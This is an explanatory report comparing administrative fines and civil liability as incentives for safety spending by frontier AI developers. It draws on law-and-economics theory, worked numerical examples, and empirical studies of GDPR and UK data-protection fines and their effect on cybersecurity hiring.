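# Administrative fines and civil liability as incentives for AI safety spending

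## How a fine and a damages claim each push a firm to spend on safety

Administrative fines and civil liability can both make a company pay for unsafe conduct. A public authority imposes an administrative fine for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was harmed, and the money goes to the state. Civil liability is the duty to pay the people one has harmed, who enforce it by suing. Managers who expect to pay for carelessness under either one have a reason to put money, staff and research time into lowering the chance or size of harm (safety spending). Legislators who want more safety spending from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, can use either instrument or both.

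Fines and damages claims are used because a firm pays the full cost of its own precautions, while other people bear much of the harm if it skimps. When hackers steal a company's customer records, for example, the customers lose valuable personal information and the company often carries on much as before. Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum (2023), in *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement*, offered this as one explanation for the slow growth of security budgets.

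AI developers are in a similar position. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) pointed out that many potential harms from AI systems fall on third parties. Their example is non-consensual intimate imagery, where the victim bears the distress and the developer's costs don't reflect it. They expect developers' incentive to prevent harm to be weakest when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Competition also weakens this incentive, since a developer that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. These are reasons to expect developers to spend too little on safety, but they don't show how much developers actually underspend.

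The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that a developer could lose its users' trust by releasing risky models, so its long-run incentive to invest in safety might be stronger than short-term competition suggests. According to the economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005), market pressure of this kind is enough when customers can see how risky a particular firm's product is. They will pay less for a dangerous product, so the firm takes the right amount of care even without liability. If customers know only the average risk across the industry, a careful firm cannot charge extra for its care, and without liability no firm takes any. People who are not customers cannot put this pressure on a firm, because they buy nothing from it.

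Many of the people AI puts at risk are strangers to the developer, and much of what developers learn from internal safety tests stays inside the company. Reputation therefore probably gives developers some incentive to spend on safety, mostly where the harm is public and people can trace it to one developer.

### The forms of liability, and how a fine differs

Most civil claims over accidents rest on negligence, which makes defendants liable only if they took less than reasonable care. According to the US Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the person suing must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed them a duty, breached it, and thereby caused them an injury that the law recognises. Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays, however careful they were. Shavell wrote that courts reserve this rule mainly for especially dangerous activities, such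 as the use of explosives.

Under US product liability law, makers and sellers are strictly liable for harm done by defective products, meaning the injured person need not show that the seller was careless. They must still show that the product was defective when sold and that the defect caused the injury. For AI, the hard part may be proving causation. Bengio and colleagues observed that harms can be difficult to trace to specific design choices, and that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users.

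A winning claimant normally gets only compensation for the loss. A driver who negligently does 3,000 dollars of damage owes 3,000 dollars. In exceptional cases of egregious conduct, US courts can add punitive damages above the victim's loss to punish and deter, though the Constitution and statutes may limit the amount.

The plain pattern looks like this, and each row has exceptions.

| | Administrative fine | Civil liability |
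| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers payment | Breach of a rule | Harm to someone (plus a lack of reasonable care, under negligence) |
| Who starts the case | A public authority | The person harmed |
| What determines the sum | Mainly the gravity of the breach, often up to a legal ceiling | The victim's loss |
| Who receives the money | The state | The victim |

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides for both fines and damages, so it shows how the two apply to the same conduct. In *GP v juris GmbH* (2024), a German lawyer told a legal database company to stop sending him marketing, but the leaflets kept coming. He sued for the loss of control over his personal data. The European Court of Justice held that an infringement alone did not entitle him to compensation. He also had to prove that it had caused him damage, though the damage could be slight.

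A regulator can impose a fine under the same law even if no one was harmed, but only if the firm was at fault. *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Administrative Fines* (Pingen, 2024) reports two rulings of December 2023 under which a regulator may fine only an intentional or negligent infringement. Legislators can also make a fine depend on harm. Until 2015, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had to prove substantial damage and distress before it could fine a firm under the rules on electronic marketing.

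Fines and damages are also calculated differently. Under Article 83 of the GDPR, regulators must make every fine "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". They weigh the gravity and duration of the violation, the number of people affected, intent, and what the firm gained or saved from it. The maximum fine for serious infringements is 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

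None of this applied to the German lawyer's claim. The European Court of Justice held that damages under the GDPR are meant to compensate, not punish, so they cannot exceed the loss, and repeated infringements do not by themselves increase them. The court added that the right to compensation is likely to discourage repeated unlawful conduct. This deterrence is a side effect, since courts set the amount to compensate for the loss.

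According to the ICO's *How we are funded*, the regulator passes its fine income to the UK government's general account, the Consolidated Fund, except for a capped amount that it has kept since April 2022 to cover certain enforcement and litigation costs. Damages don't always go entirely to the victim either. In the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability*, some states require that part of any punitive damages go to a state fund. Who receives the money makes no difference to the firm that pays, but it affects who brings a case, since a victim sues in the hope of a payment and an official does not.

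### How much care, and who pays for it

Economists have a standard way of asking how much a firm ought to spend. Let *x* be the money that the firm spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident given that spending, and *H* the harm if the accident happens. The total cost to everyone, firm and victims together, is

*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*

and the best level of care is the *x* that makes this sum smallest. More spending lowers the chance of an accident, but each further million achieves less than the one before. The best point comes where the last dollar of care removes exactly one dollar of expected harm. Some risk remains at that point, because removing it would cost more than it is worth.

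The firm looks at a different sum. It minimises *x* plus its own expected sanction, meaning the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the firm must always pay for the full harm, its expected sanction is *p*(*x*)*H*, the two sums are identical, and the firm acting selfishly picks the level of care that is best for everyone. If it never pays, its cheapest choice is to spend nothing. (This treats the firm as risk neutral, so that a 1% chance of losing 10 billion dollars weighs on it exactly as much as a certain loss of 100 million.)

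Shavell also gives a yes-or-no version, in which care is worth taking if it costs less than the reduction in expected harm. Suppose a safety programme costs a company 50 million dollars a year and cuts the yearly chance of a 10 billion dollar accident from 2% to 1%. Expected harm falls from 200 million dollars a year to 100 million, so the programme is worth 100 million a year, twice its cost. Whether the company buys it depends on the legal rule the company faces.

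| Rule | Company's yearly cost without the programme (millions of dollars) | Company's yearly cost with it (millions of dollars) | Does it buy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It never pays | 0 | 50 | No |
| Strict liability, certain to pay in full | 200 | 150 | Yes |
| Negligence, where reasonable care means having the programme | 200 | 50 | Yes |
| A certain fine of 60 million for each year without the programme | 60 | 50 | Yes |

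In the last row, a fine of 60 million has the same effect on the purchase as a damages bill of 10 billion, because the company would pay the fine every year and the damages, on average, once in fifty years. This holds only if the authority notices the missing programme every year. If it found out only after an accident, the fine would have to exceed 2.5 billion to make the purchase worthwhile. In every row, the company's decision depends on how much the programme reduces its expected sanction, and the size of the penalty alone is a poor guide to that.

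More safety spending is not always better, even when a firm pays for all the harm it causes. Suppose a second programme, also costing 50 million a year, would cut the chance of harm from 1% to 0.7%, saving 30 million a year in expected harm. On these numbers, a strictly liable firm would be right to reject it, because it would cost more than it saved.

The company buys the safety programme under either negligence or strict liability, but the two rules leave different people with the remaining risk. With the programme in place, an accident is still 1% likely each year. Strict liability makes the company bear that 100 million of expected harm, while negligence leaves it with the victims because the company took reasonable care. This can determine whether the company stays in the business. Say its activity brings in 120 million a year before any safety or accident costs. Under negligence it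 clears 70 million and carries on. Once the harm to others is counted, the activity loses 30 million a year, so a strictly liable company would stop. Shavell's main theoretical objection to negligence concerns this choice about how much of an activity to do, which he calls the activity level. A fine for lacking the programme has the same weakness, because a compliant company pays nothing for the harm it still causes. For an AI developer, the activity would be training or releasing a model.

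Officials and judges also need to know different things. Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, Shavell notes, it must also work out the right level of care and find out what the defendant actually did. An authority that fines firms for lacking a programme must do much the same, but before any accident has shown where the danger lies.

All of this assumes that the company is sure to pay. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) bases his comparison of liability and regulation partly on two ways this assumption can fail: the harm may exceed the firm's assets, or nobody may sue. His other two considerations are who knows more about the risk and what each system costs to run.

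### Spending, outcomes and share prices

Researchers who test these ideas on real firms can rarely observe *p* or *H*. Some measure safety spending or a proxy for it. Koutroumpis and colleagues used the share of job advertisements that ask for cybersecurity skills, which measures intended rather than actual hiring. Others count outcomes such as accidents, injuries or breaches, and still others use share prices, which reflect what investors expect the firm to earn. Reports of such studies often confuse these measures, for example by treating a fall in a fined company's share price as evidence that its products became safer.

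If the company in the worked example moves from never paying for accidents to strict liability, its safety spending rises by 50 million a year and the chance of an accident halves. Its shares should fall, because it now bears an extra 150 million a year in costs. Someone watching for accidents would probably see no change, because the chance of ten years without one is about 82% without the safety programme and 90% with it. When disasters are rare, a clean record is therefore very weak evidence of whether a firm has bought safety measures.

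Spending can also rise without any gain in safety. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 data breaches from 2005 to 2013, and found that using more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. It helped, over time, in hospitals that built security into their daily routines, but not in those that adopted it mainly for show. The study inferred statistically which hospitals belonged to each group, partly from their breach records, so the difference in results is less independent evidence than it sounds. The broader point still holds that firms can spend money on the appearance of safety.

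The GDPR's measured effect on data theft depends on whether one counts breaches or exposed records. Frailey (2024), in *The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data*, used records of stolen data packages circulating online and estimated that the GDPR cut the number of packages from regulated countries by about 60%. The total number of stolen records showed no statistically significant change, because the remaining packages were larger, by nearly 70% in the long run. He attributes this to hackers concentrating on big targets once small ones were no longer worth the effort.

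*Regulating data* (Motoki and Pinto, 2025) compared share prices, investment and safety, measured by reported breaches, at US firms that were subject to the GDPR and US firms that were not. The exposed firms lost 0.7 to 1.1% of their market value relative to the others in the week enforcement began, but afterwards they invested more and became less likely to report a breach.

The price drop is a poor measure of deterrence, though, because Motoki and Pinto attribute part of it to slower sales growth, which has nothing to do with security. The comparison group consisted of healthcare, banking and insurance firms, which already had stricter data rules, according to the University of East Anglia, where Motoki works. Anything else that set those industries apart after 2018 could distort the estimates. The fall in breaches was also small in absolute terms, about ten a year.

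Motoki and Pinto estimated that the avoided leaks would have cost firms 205 to 561 million dollars a year to clean up. This estimate excludes the losses to the people whose records would have leaked, which are the part of *H* that a firm has least reason to count.

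## When economic theory prefers fines and when it prefers liability

Companies often pay no compensation for the harm they cause. In the worked example so far, a strictly liable company was certain to pay in full, so it bought the 50 million dollar safety programme. Suppose victims win compensation in only 30% of cases, because some can't prove what caused their injury and others never sue. The programme still prevents 100 million dollars a year in expected harm, but it now saves the company only 30 million, so the company declines it. The company would also decline it at any other success rate below 50%.

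The textbook remedy is a larger penalty. If the company has only a chance *q* of having to pay for a harm *H*, its expected sanction is *qH*, which is less than the harm. To bring the expected sanction back up to *H*, the penalty has to be

*H* / *q*

Damages should equal the harm divided by the chance of paying, so a 30% chance calls for damages of about 3.3 times the harm, or 33 billion dollars for a 10 billion dollar accident. Jeremy Bentham put this rule forward in 1789. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, made the trade-off between the chance and the size of a punishment central to the economics of law enforcement. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, give the same formula for the best fine when the chance of detection is fixed. If the violator has less money than the formula requires, the best fine takes all of it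 and still deters too little.

In a US civil case, the extra 23 billion would have to come as punitive damages. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argued in *Punitive Damages* that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award these if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. US courts look instead for egregious conduct. Under the deterrence test, a company whose airliner crashes in front of thousands of witnesses would owe no punitive damages, however reckless it had been, because it was never likely to escape liability.

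The same calculation applies to fines, but the sums are smaller. If an audit has a 20% chance each year of finding that the programme is missing, a fine of 250 million costs the company an average of 50 million a year. The programme costs the same amount, so any larger fine makes it worth buying. If victims win 30% of the time, damages would have to exceed 16.7 billion to have the same effect.

Errors about *q* also do more damage under strict liability. If a court multiplies damages by 3.3 when victims win 60% of the time, the company expects to pay about twice the harm it does. It will then buy the second programme from the earlier example, which costs 50 million a year and prevents only 30 million of harm. An excessive fine for lacking the first programme doesn't cause this overspending as long as auditors make no mistakes, because a company that has the programme never pays the fine.

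### Why certainty and severity are not interchangeable

A 20% chance of a 250 million fine and a 1% chance of a 5 billion fine both have an expected value of 50 million, so by this arithmetic they deter equally. Polinsky and Shavell show that if violators are risk neutral, the cheapest policy is the largest fine they can pay, with a correspondingly low chance of detection, because inspectors cost money and larger fines mostly don't. They add that the authority should then tolerate some violations, because the inspectors needed to prevent them would cost more than the harm.

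Many economists find this result unrealistic, as Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge. Juries may be less willing to convict when the punishment is huge, and violators may put more effort into hiding. Becker showed that people who dislike risk respond more to the size of a punishment than to its probability, and that the reverse holds for people who enjoy risk. Those with experience of the courts generally held that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, so he concluded that offenders enjoy risk, at least in the relevant range.

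That conclusion was about criminals, but there are simpler reasons to expect certainty to matter more for companies. One is that delay reduces the real cost of a fine. If the company appeals and pays the 250 million fine five years later, and its money earns 10% a year until then, the fine costs it only about 155 million in today's terms. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected cost is 31 million a year, and the company again declines the programme. Another reason is that the law may cap fines. The GDPR sets a maximum of 4% of turnover for serious infringements by large firms. Under that cap, a company with 5 billion in turnover would pay at most 200 million, so the authority would have to catch it at least one year in four to make the programme worthwhile.

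The people who decide on safety spending may also have left their jobs before a rare penalty comes. With a 20% yearly chance of detection, the company has about an even chance of being fined during a manager's three years in the job. With a 1% yearly chance, the chance of a fine in that time is about 3%, and a manager who treats such small chances as zero won't react even to a 5 billion fine.

The case for rare inspections and huge fines is weak for frontier AI, because few companies train such models. An authority could inspect each of them every year, and a fine slightly above 50 million would then be enough. The authority would need staff who could tell a working safety programme from one that exists only on paper, and finding them would probably be harder than funding the inspections.

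### Shavell's four considerations

The four considerations in Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* are knowledge of the risk, ability to pay, the chance of a suit and administrative costs. They favor liability for some dangers and regulation for others. Three cases illustrate this: an electric heater whose wiring overheats, a factory chemical that slightly raises the rate of lung disease across a region, and a frontier AI model.

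Liability has an advantage for the heater because its maker knows the design and what a safer one would cost, while a regulator would have to learn this for thousands of products. Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, formalises this. In Shavell's model, each firm knows how much harm it could do but the regulator knows only the spread across firms, so a uniform rule is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

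The chemical is a harder case because its effect on lungs is the same for every factory that emits it, so no single factory has much reason to pay for the medical research. Shavell extends his model to cover this, with a regulator that knows something about the danger that firms don't. Firms that underestimate the danger then take even less care than they would if the chance of escaping payment were the only problem.

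A frontier developer has the test results and the engineers, so it knows far more about its model than any official does. But nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe with much confidence, and a government may know more about some things, such as how close a hostile group is to building a weapon. A law could also make developers hand over their test results. The developer's knowledge is therefore a weaker argument for liability than the heater maker's knowledge is.

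Ability to pay raises no difficulty for the heater, because the fires are small compared with the maker's assets and it can insure against them. Shavell notes that even a large firm can often do much more harm than it could pay for. This may be true of the chemical factory, and it is true of any AI developer in the worst cases. (With less than 5 billion dollars to lose, the company in the example would decline the programme even if every victim were certain to win.)

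The chance of a suit depends mostly on whether victims know who hurt them. Polinsky and Shavell treat such knowledge as an important reason to leave enforcement to private lawsuits, which make use of it. Someone whose kitchen was burnt by a heater knows who made the heater, but a person with lung disease can't tell which factory caused it, or whether any did. AI causes harms of both kinds. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice has a transcript, but someone defrauded by a criminal using an AI model will probably never learn which model it was.

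*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) compares the running costs of liability and regulation, using the examples of felling a tree in one's own garden and air pollution. The threat of a suit is enough to make people careful with trees, and a system of felling permits would cost far more. With air pollution, a well-designed rule is cheaper than millions of separate suits. A later article, *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012), focuses on a general saving from liability, which is that a court examines only firms that have caused harm, while an authority must also inspect the rest. In the worked example, the authority would audit the company about ten times in fifty years, while a court could expect to examine one accident if the company did not run the programme. However, a 10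 billion dollar accident could bring thousands of claims at once.

Shavell concluded that societies already act sensibly in leaving typical accidents mainly to liability and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. AI can cause both kinds of harm. Everyday injuries that leave a record resemble the heater example. Catastrophes resemble the chemical example because the developer couldn't pay for all the harm and might not be sued. The main argument left for liability in those cases is that the developer knows its model best, but that knowledge is of little use if the developer has no reason to act on it.

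### Using both at once

Lawmakers often use both. US drug makers must test their products before sale and remain liable for injuries afterwards. Shavell gave a formal reason for this, which can be shown by extending the example to three companies. Each can buy the same two programmes, which cost $50 million a year each. The first cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1%, and the second cuts it further to 0.7%. The companies differ only in the harm an accident would cause, which is $2 billion, $10 billion or $60 billion. Victims win 30% of the time, the companies can all pay, and the regulator can't tell them apart. The table gives the harm prevented minus the cost of the programmes, in millions of dollars a year.

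| Policy | 2 billion accident | 10 billion accident | 60 billion accident | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible | 0 | 50 | 680 | 730 |
| Liability only | 0 | 0 | 680 | 680 |
| Rule requiring both programmes | −74 | 30 | 680 | 636 |
| Rule requiring the first programme | −30 | 50 | 550 | 570 |
| Rule requiring the first programme, plus liability | −30 | 50 | 680 | 700 |

Combining the rule with liability does best because the rule makes the middle company buy the programme that liability is too weak to make it buy, while liability gives the most dangerous company a reason to do more than the rule requires. A regulator should require both programmes if it relies on the rule alone, but only the first if companies also face liability. Shavell proved more generally that the best standard is lower when companies also face liability. If companies are very unlikely to be sued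 or have very little to lose, liability adds nothing, and the rule alone does just as well.

The rule needs a penalty to enforce it, and the incentives from fines and damages add together. The company with the 10 billion accident has reason to comply if doing so saves it 50 million a year, and liability provides 30 million of that. The fine has to provide only the other 20 million, so at a 20% chance of detection it can be 100 million instead of the 250 million needed without liability.

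Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objected that this argument depends on courts never correcting their error. If victims win 30% of the time, courts can multiply damages by 3.3, and liability alone would then reach the full 730 million in the table. Schmitz proved that when firms are equally wealthy and courts scale damages this way, adding a rule to liability never helps.

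On this account, unequal wealth is the better reason for using both. Multiplied damages only work on firms that can pay them, and the most dangerous company in the table would owe 200 billion. If enough firms are poor and the rest are rich, a rule sets a minimum for the poor ones and liability pushes the rich ones to go beyond it. AI developers seem to fit this description, since they range from start-ups to some of the richest companies in the world. Schmitz also pointed out that the case for using both disappears again if the regulator can set a different standard for each level of wealth, though courts might reject that as unequal treatment.

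In a 1990 paper, Kolstad and colleagues argued for using fines and liability together without assuming that firms are too poor to pay damages or that some harm never leads to a lawsuit. In their model, a firm facing negligence liability doesn't know what a court will consider reasonable care. If the company in the original example skips the first programme, it expects to pay 200 million a year multiplied by the chance that a court would have required the programme. The programme costs 50 million a year, so the company skips it if it puts that chance below 25%. Uncertainty can also push spending too high. If a court is certain to require the first programme and 60% likely to require the second, buying only the first has an expected cost of 110 million a year (50 million plus 60% of 100 million in damages). Buying both costs 100 million, so the company buys a second programme that isn't worth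 its price.

They proved that firms take too little care when this uncertainty is large enough and too much when it is small enough. Their 1987 example of large uncertainty was genetic engineering, and the uncertainty is probably also large for frontier AI now.

When a company is unsure what a court will demand, a modest rule can also change behaviour the rule doesn't cover. Say the company thinks a court is 45% likely to demand nothing, 35% likely to demand a written safety plan and 20% likely to demand the programme. It expects to lose 40 million a year without the programme and decides not to buy it. Then a law makes the written plan compulsory. The company can now rule out a court demanding nothing, and if it rescales the remaining odds, the chance that a court will demand the programme rises to 36%. Its expected loss without the programme rises to 73 million a year, so it buys the programme.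 Kolstad and colleagues conclude that the best rule usually demands less than the ideal level of care. Where firms already take too much care, a rule makes matters worse.

Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how companies revise their beliefs. A company might equally take the law as a sign that a written plan will satisfy a court, and so feel safer without the programme. Schmitz objected that in Kolstad and colleagues' model, a perfectly enforced rule set at the ideal level would be enough on its own, making liability unnecessary.

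Legislators can settle whether the plan would satisfy a court by making compliance with the rule a complete defence. According to Kolstad and colleagues, no court treated compliance that way when they wrote. With such a defence, a company that complies has nothing more to fear from lawsuits, so liability adds no incentive beyond the rule. In the table, the value of the combined policy would fall from 700 million to 570 million, and the regulator would do better to require both programmes of everyone, which would yield 636 million. An outdated rule would also remain a company's entire duty until somebody amended it, which is a bigger worry for AI than for heaters.

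Supporters of the defence can answer that it stops companies from buying a wasteful second programme or abandoning a useful product out of fear. The choice depends on whether regulators or courts are more likely to misjudge the right level of care. When a technology changes every few months, courts have the advantage of judging after the event, but companies have to decide how much care to take before they know how a court will rule.

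Deaths and serious injuries give another reason to combine fines with liability. Courts tend to base damages for a death on lost earnings, so a company pays little for causing a child's death. Shavell proposes keeping the family's damages at the financial loss, roughly what they would have insured against, and adding a fine so that the company pays for the rest of the harm. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* also assumes that compensation for death is only partial, but that potential victims can change their own exposure to the risk. Negligence liability alone is then inefficient, and the best policy may combine it with safety rules.

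These models treat rules more favorably than lawsuits. Shavell allows for suits that fail but assumes that every firm meets the regulator's standard, and Kolstad and colleagues also assume certain enforcement. A real authority has to find violations, and the law usually caps the fines it can impose, so its rules have their own *q*. If the table's rule were backed by a 20% chance of a 50 million fine, the middle company's expected gain from complying would be 10 million in avoided fines and 30 million in lower damages. That is less than compliance would cost, so the company would ignore the rule.

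### A model of the AI supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) makes the same assumption about enforcement but adds a chain of companies behind each product, which the older theory lacks. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, and the provider bears none of this directly.

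The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety training and then bargains with each agency over the price of access. The agencies can pay for further safety training on their own data before they compete for customers. More safety data makes accidents rarer, but each extra batch helps less than the last.

The provider has a reason to spend on safety even though it pays for no accidents, because agencies will pay more for a safer model. But it captures only part of that value in bargaining, so it may spend less than would be best for the industry. The agencies generally spend more than would maximise industry profit, since each gains an advantage over its rivals by having fewer costly accidents. They may still spend too little, because industry profit and even the main welfare measure leave out the harm that accidents do to customers. Adding competitors can also reduce total safety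 spending, because each agency then earns and spends less, until there are enough agencies for the provider's own spending to offset the decline.

Tsoy then adds regulation. A minimum standard for the provider, checked by audit, never lowers total safety investment, although the agencies invest less when the provider invests more. A standard for the agencies has no effect if it requires less than they would do anyway. If either standard is too high, the provider may leave the market or agencies may give up the model. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one firm, weak safety rules could reduce safety. Tsoy doesn't find this, and attributes the earlier result to a simpler account of costs and competition.

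Fines for accidents also raise safety spending, but they lower profits and may slow adoption. Larger fines have diminishing returns. In the simplest case, where doubling the safety data halves the accident rate, doubling what an accident costs the agencies raises the amount of safety data they aim for by about 41%. Subsidies for safety training avoid the loss of profit, but the government has to pay for them.

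Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers ordinary errors such as toxic replies and bad advice. The assumption of perfect enforcement matters even for these errors. If the regulator always imposes a fine that doubles the cost of an accident, the agencies' target for safety data rises by 41%. If the regulator imposes the same fine one time in five, it adds only 20% to the expected cost, and the target rises by about 10%.

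## What data protection fines did to security spending

In theory, a regulator can strengthen the threat of fines by making them more likely or larger. The UK did both in data protection. In 2015 it reduced what the ICO had to prove before fining a firm, and in 2018 it raised the maximum fine from 500,000 pounds to 17.5 million pounds or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Koutroumpis and colleagues used these two changes to estimate how much the threat of fines increases security hiring. Their estimates are large, but fines probably explain only part of them.

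### How large the fines can be

The GDPR, which the 2018 change brought into UK law, has two maximum fines. The higher one, which people usually quote, is 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover. It applies to breaches of the GDPR's basic principles, such as using people's data without a legal ground. The lower one, 10 million euros or 2%, applies to more practical duties. According to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), these include designing products with data protection in mind, keeping records and reporting breaches. The lower maximum also covers the duty to keep data secure, but security is one of the basic principles too, so a regulator can apply the higher maximum to a serious failure.

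Tying the maximum fine to turnover stops it from becoming trivial for large firms, and the EU's AI Act does this too. For the company in the worked example, even a guaranteed fine every year at the old UK maximum would have been about 1% of the cost of the safety programme. The new maximum is 4% of turnover, or 200 million dollars on the company's turnover of 5 billion.

Even the record GDPR fine was well below the maximum. Meta, the owner of Facebook, was fined 1.2 billion euros, which is just under 1% of its 2023 revenue, going by the revenue figure in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025).

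Meta was fined for sending European users' data to the United States, which also had nothing to do with hackers. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) reports that by March 2026 EU regulators had imposed 833 fines, worth about 3 billion euros, on companies for using data without a sufficient legal ground. Much of the money was therefore for what firms do with data, which gives them little reason to spend more on guarding it. The UK's recent fines are more relevant to security. The law firm Slaughter and May counts six GDPR fines by the ICO in 2025, up from two in 2024. The six totalled over 20 million pounds, including 14 million for the outsourcing company Capita, and Slaughter and May advised its clients to make sure their security was robust.

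### Security hiring in exposed industries

Koutroumpis and colleagues first measured each industry's contact with the regulator using the ICO's logs from 2012 to mid-2018, which listed 5,783 cases of action against 1,819 firms. They counted these firms by industry and classed the top quarter of industries as highly exposed. Finance had the most firms, followed by wholesale and retail trade, and manufacturing was the least exposed.

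They then took a nearly complete collection of UK online job advertisements, 6 to 9 million a year, and counted an advertisement as a cyber job if it asked for at least one of 87 skills, from malware analysis to data privacy. For each industry in each local labour market, they calculated how the share of cyber jobs changed after 2015 and after 2018, then compared the changes in exposed industries with those in the others. This removes the effect of permanent differences between industries and of any rise in demand for security staff that affected all industries equally.

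In 2015, about 1% of job advertisements asked for cyber skills. Compared with 2015, the share in 2016 to 2018 had risen by 0.26 percentage points more in exposed industries than in others, and in 2019 and 2020 it had risen by 0.53 points more. These differences equal 26% and 52% of the 2015 share.

A separate analysis followed about 4,000 firms that had each posted at least 100 job advertisements. It compared each firm with itself over time, so a change in which firms were hiring can't produce the result. In 2015, only about 13 in every 10,000 of these firms' advertisements asked for cyber skills. Exposure to the regulator added about 5 per 10,000 (37%) and then between 9 and 10 (73%). Koutroumpis and colleagues presented the same hiring estimates in August 2023.

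These studies measured spending or the intention to spend, not breaches. Angst and colleagues found in their hospital study that buying more security does not reliably reduce breaches.

### How much of the rise fines can explain

The ICO rarely fined anyone. Of the 5,783 actions, about 37 were fines and 18 were enforcement notices, which order a firm to do or stop something. Nearly 98% were advice or a request for a one-off correction. An "exposed" industry is therefore mostly one that draws many complaints, usually because it has many customers and holds a lot of their data. Such industries might have hired more security staff as hacking grew, regardless of the law.

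Before 2015, hiring in exposed industries followed the same trend as in the others, which supports the study's findings. The estimated effects also grew a little, to 0.30 and 0.59 points, when Koutroumpis and colleagues gave fines and enforcement notices more weight in the index. However, the index is based on logs that run to mid-2018, so it partly reflects what happened after the 2015 change whose effect it is supposed to isolate. Leaving out manufacturing also lowered the later estimate from 52% to 42% and made the earlier one less certain.

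The unadjusted shares are worth looking at, because they show where the gap came from.

| Cyber jobs as a share of all advertisements | 2012 | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly exposed industries | 0.86% | 1.06% | 1.31% | 1.74% |
| Other industries | 1.00% | 1.32% | 1.48% | 1.45% |

In exposed industries, the share grew about as fast in the three years after 2015 (24%) as in the three years before (23%). The gap opened because growth elsewhere slowed from 32% to 12%. Crediting the 2015 change with the gap therefore requires assuming that growth in exposed industries would also have slowed without it. That may be true, but it is weaker evidence than a clear rise in their growth would have been.

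In the two years after 2018, the cyber share of job ads rose by a third in exposed industries and fell slightly elsewhere. But three quarters of that rise came in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. If shops and other service firms stopped advertising for ordinary staff but still wanted security staff, the cyber share would have risen without any extra security jobs. The study controls for local shocks, but not for shocks that hit some industries harder than others.

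There is also no obvious reason why the 2015 change would have affected security hiring. It amended the rules on electronic marketing, which deal mainly with nuisance calls, unwanted emails and cookies. Firms may have taken the change as a sign that the regulator was getting tougher, but a simpler explanation is that they began preparing for the GDPR, which the EU adopted in April 2016, two years before it took effect. The gap in the local labour market data became clear only in 2017, which fits this explanation better. If so, some of the 26% was an early response to the GDPR's very large fines.

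The 2018 law changed much more than the size of fines. It also gave firms 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator, and they have to detect a breach before they can report it. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) argues that breach notification does push firms to improve security, but that its effect would be difficult to separate from that of the GDPR in general. The effect of fines is difficult to separate for the same reason. Some of the new jobs may have been for people who document compliance, since the list of cyber skills includes information governance and data privacy.

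Job advertisements are also an imperfect measure of hiring. Koutroumpis and colleagues cite a government survey in which cyber-sector firms described 35% of their vacancies as hard to fill. When skilled people are scarce, firms may advertise more without gaining staff. A firm that responds to the law by paying an outside security company posts no advertisement, so it isn't counted.

A rough calculation suggests that the expected fine at the time can't fully explain the rise in 2016 to 2018. Before 2018 the ICO fined about five businesses a year, and no fine could exceed 500,000 pounds, so all UK businesses together faced at most about 2.6 million pounds a year in fines. That would not pay for many security specialists across the whole economy. If the law did cause the rise, firms must have been responding to the fines they expected in future, to the embarrassment of a public penalty, or to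 an exaggerated idea of the risk.

In the survey for the UK government's *Impact of GDPR on cyber security outcomes*, most organisations had raised their security spending over the previous three years. These were self-reports, and the survey had no comparison group of organisations unaffected by the GDPR. Motoki and Pinto used US firms as a comparison group and found higher investment after the GDPR, though their study has the problems described earlier. It seems likely that the GDPR as a whole raised security spending, but nobody has shown how much of the increase would have happened with the same duties and smaller fines.

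### Frequent fines and very large ones

Koutroumpis and colleagues treat the 2015 change as a test of more frequent fines and the 2018 change as a test of very large ones. They conclude that both work, but that very large fines have a much stronger effect, which varies more across firms. The table shows the extra cyber jobs per 10,000 advertisements at exposed firms of each kind.

| Type of firm | 2016 to 2018 (easier fines) | 2019 and 2020 (higher maximum) |
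| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses a lot of data | 4.7 | 13.3 |
| Uses less data | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Holds a lot of cash | 6.5 | 13.5 |
| Holds less cash | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Younger | 6.7 | 13.8 |
| Older | 5.2 | 6.5 |

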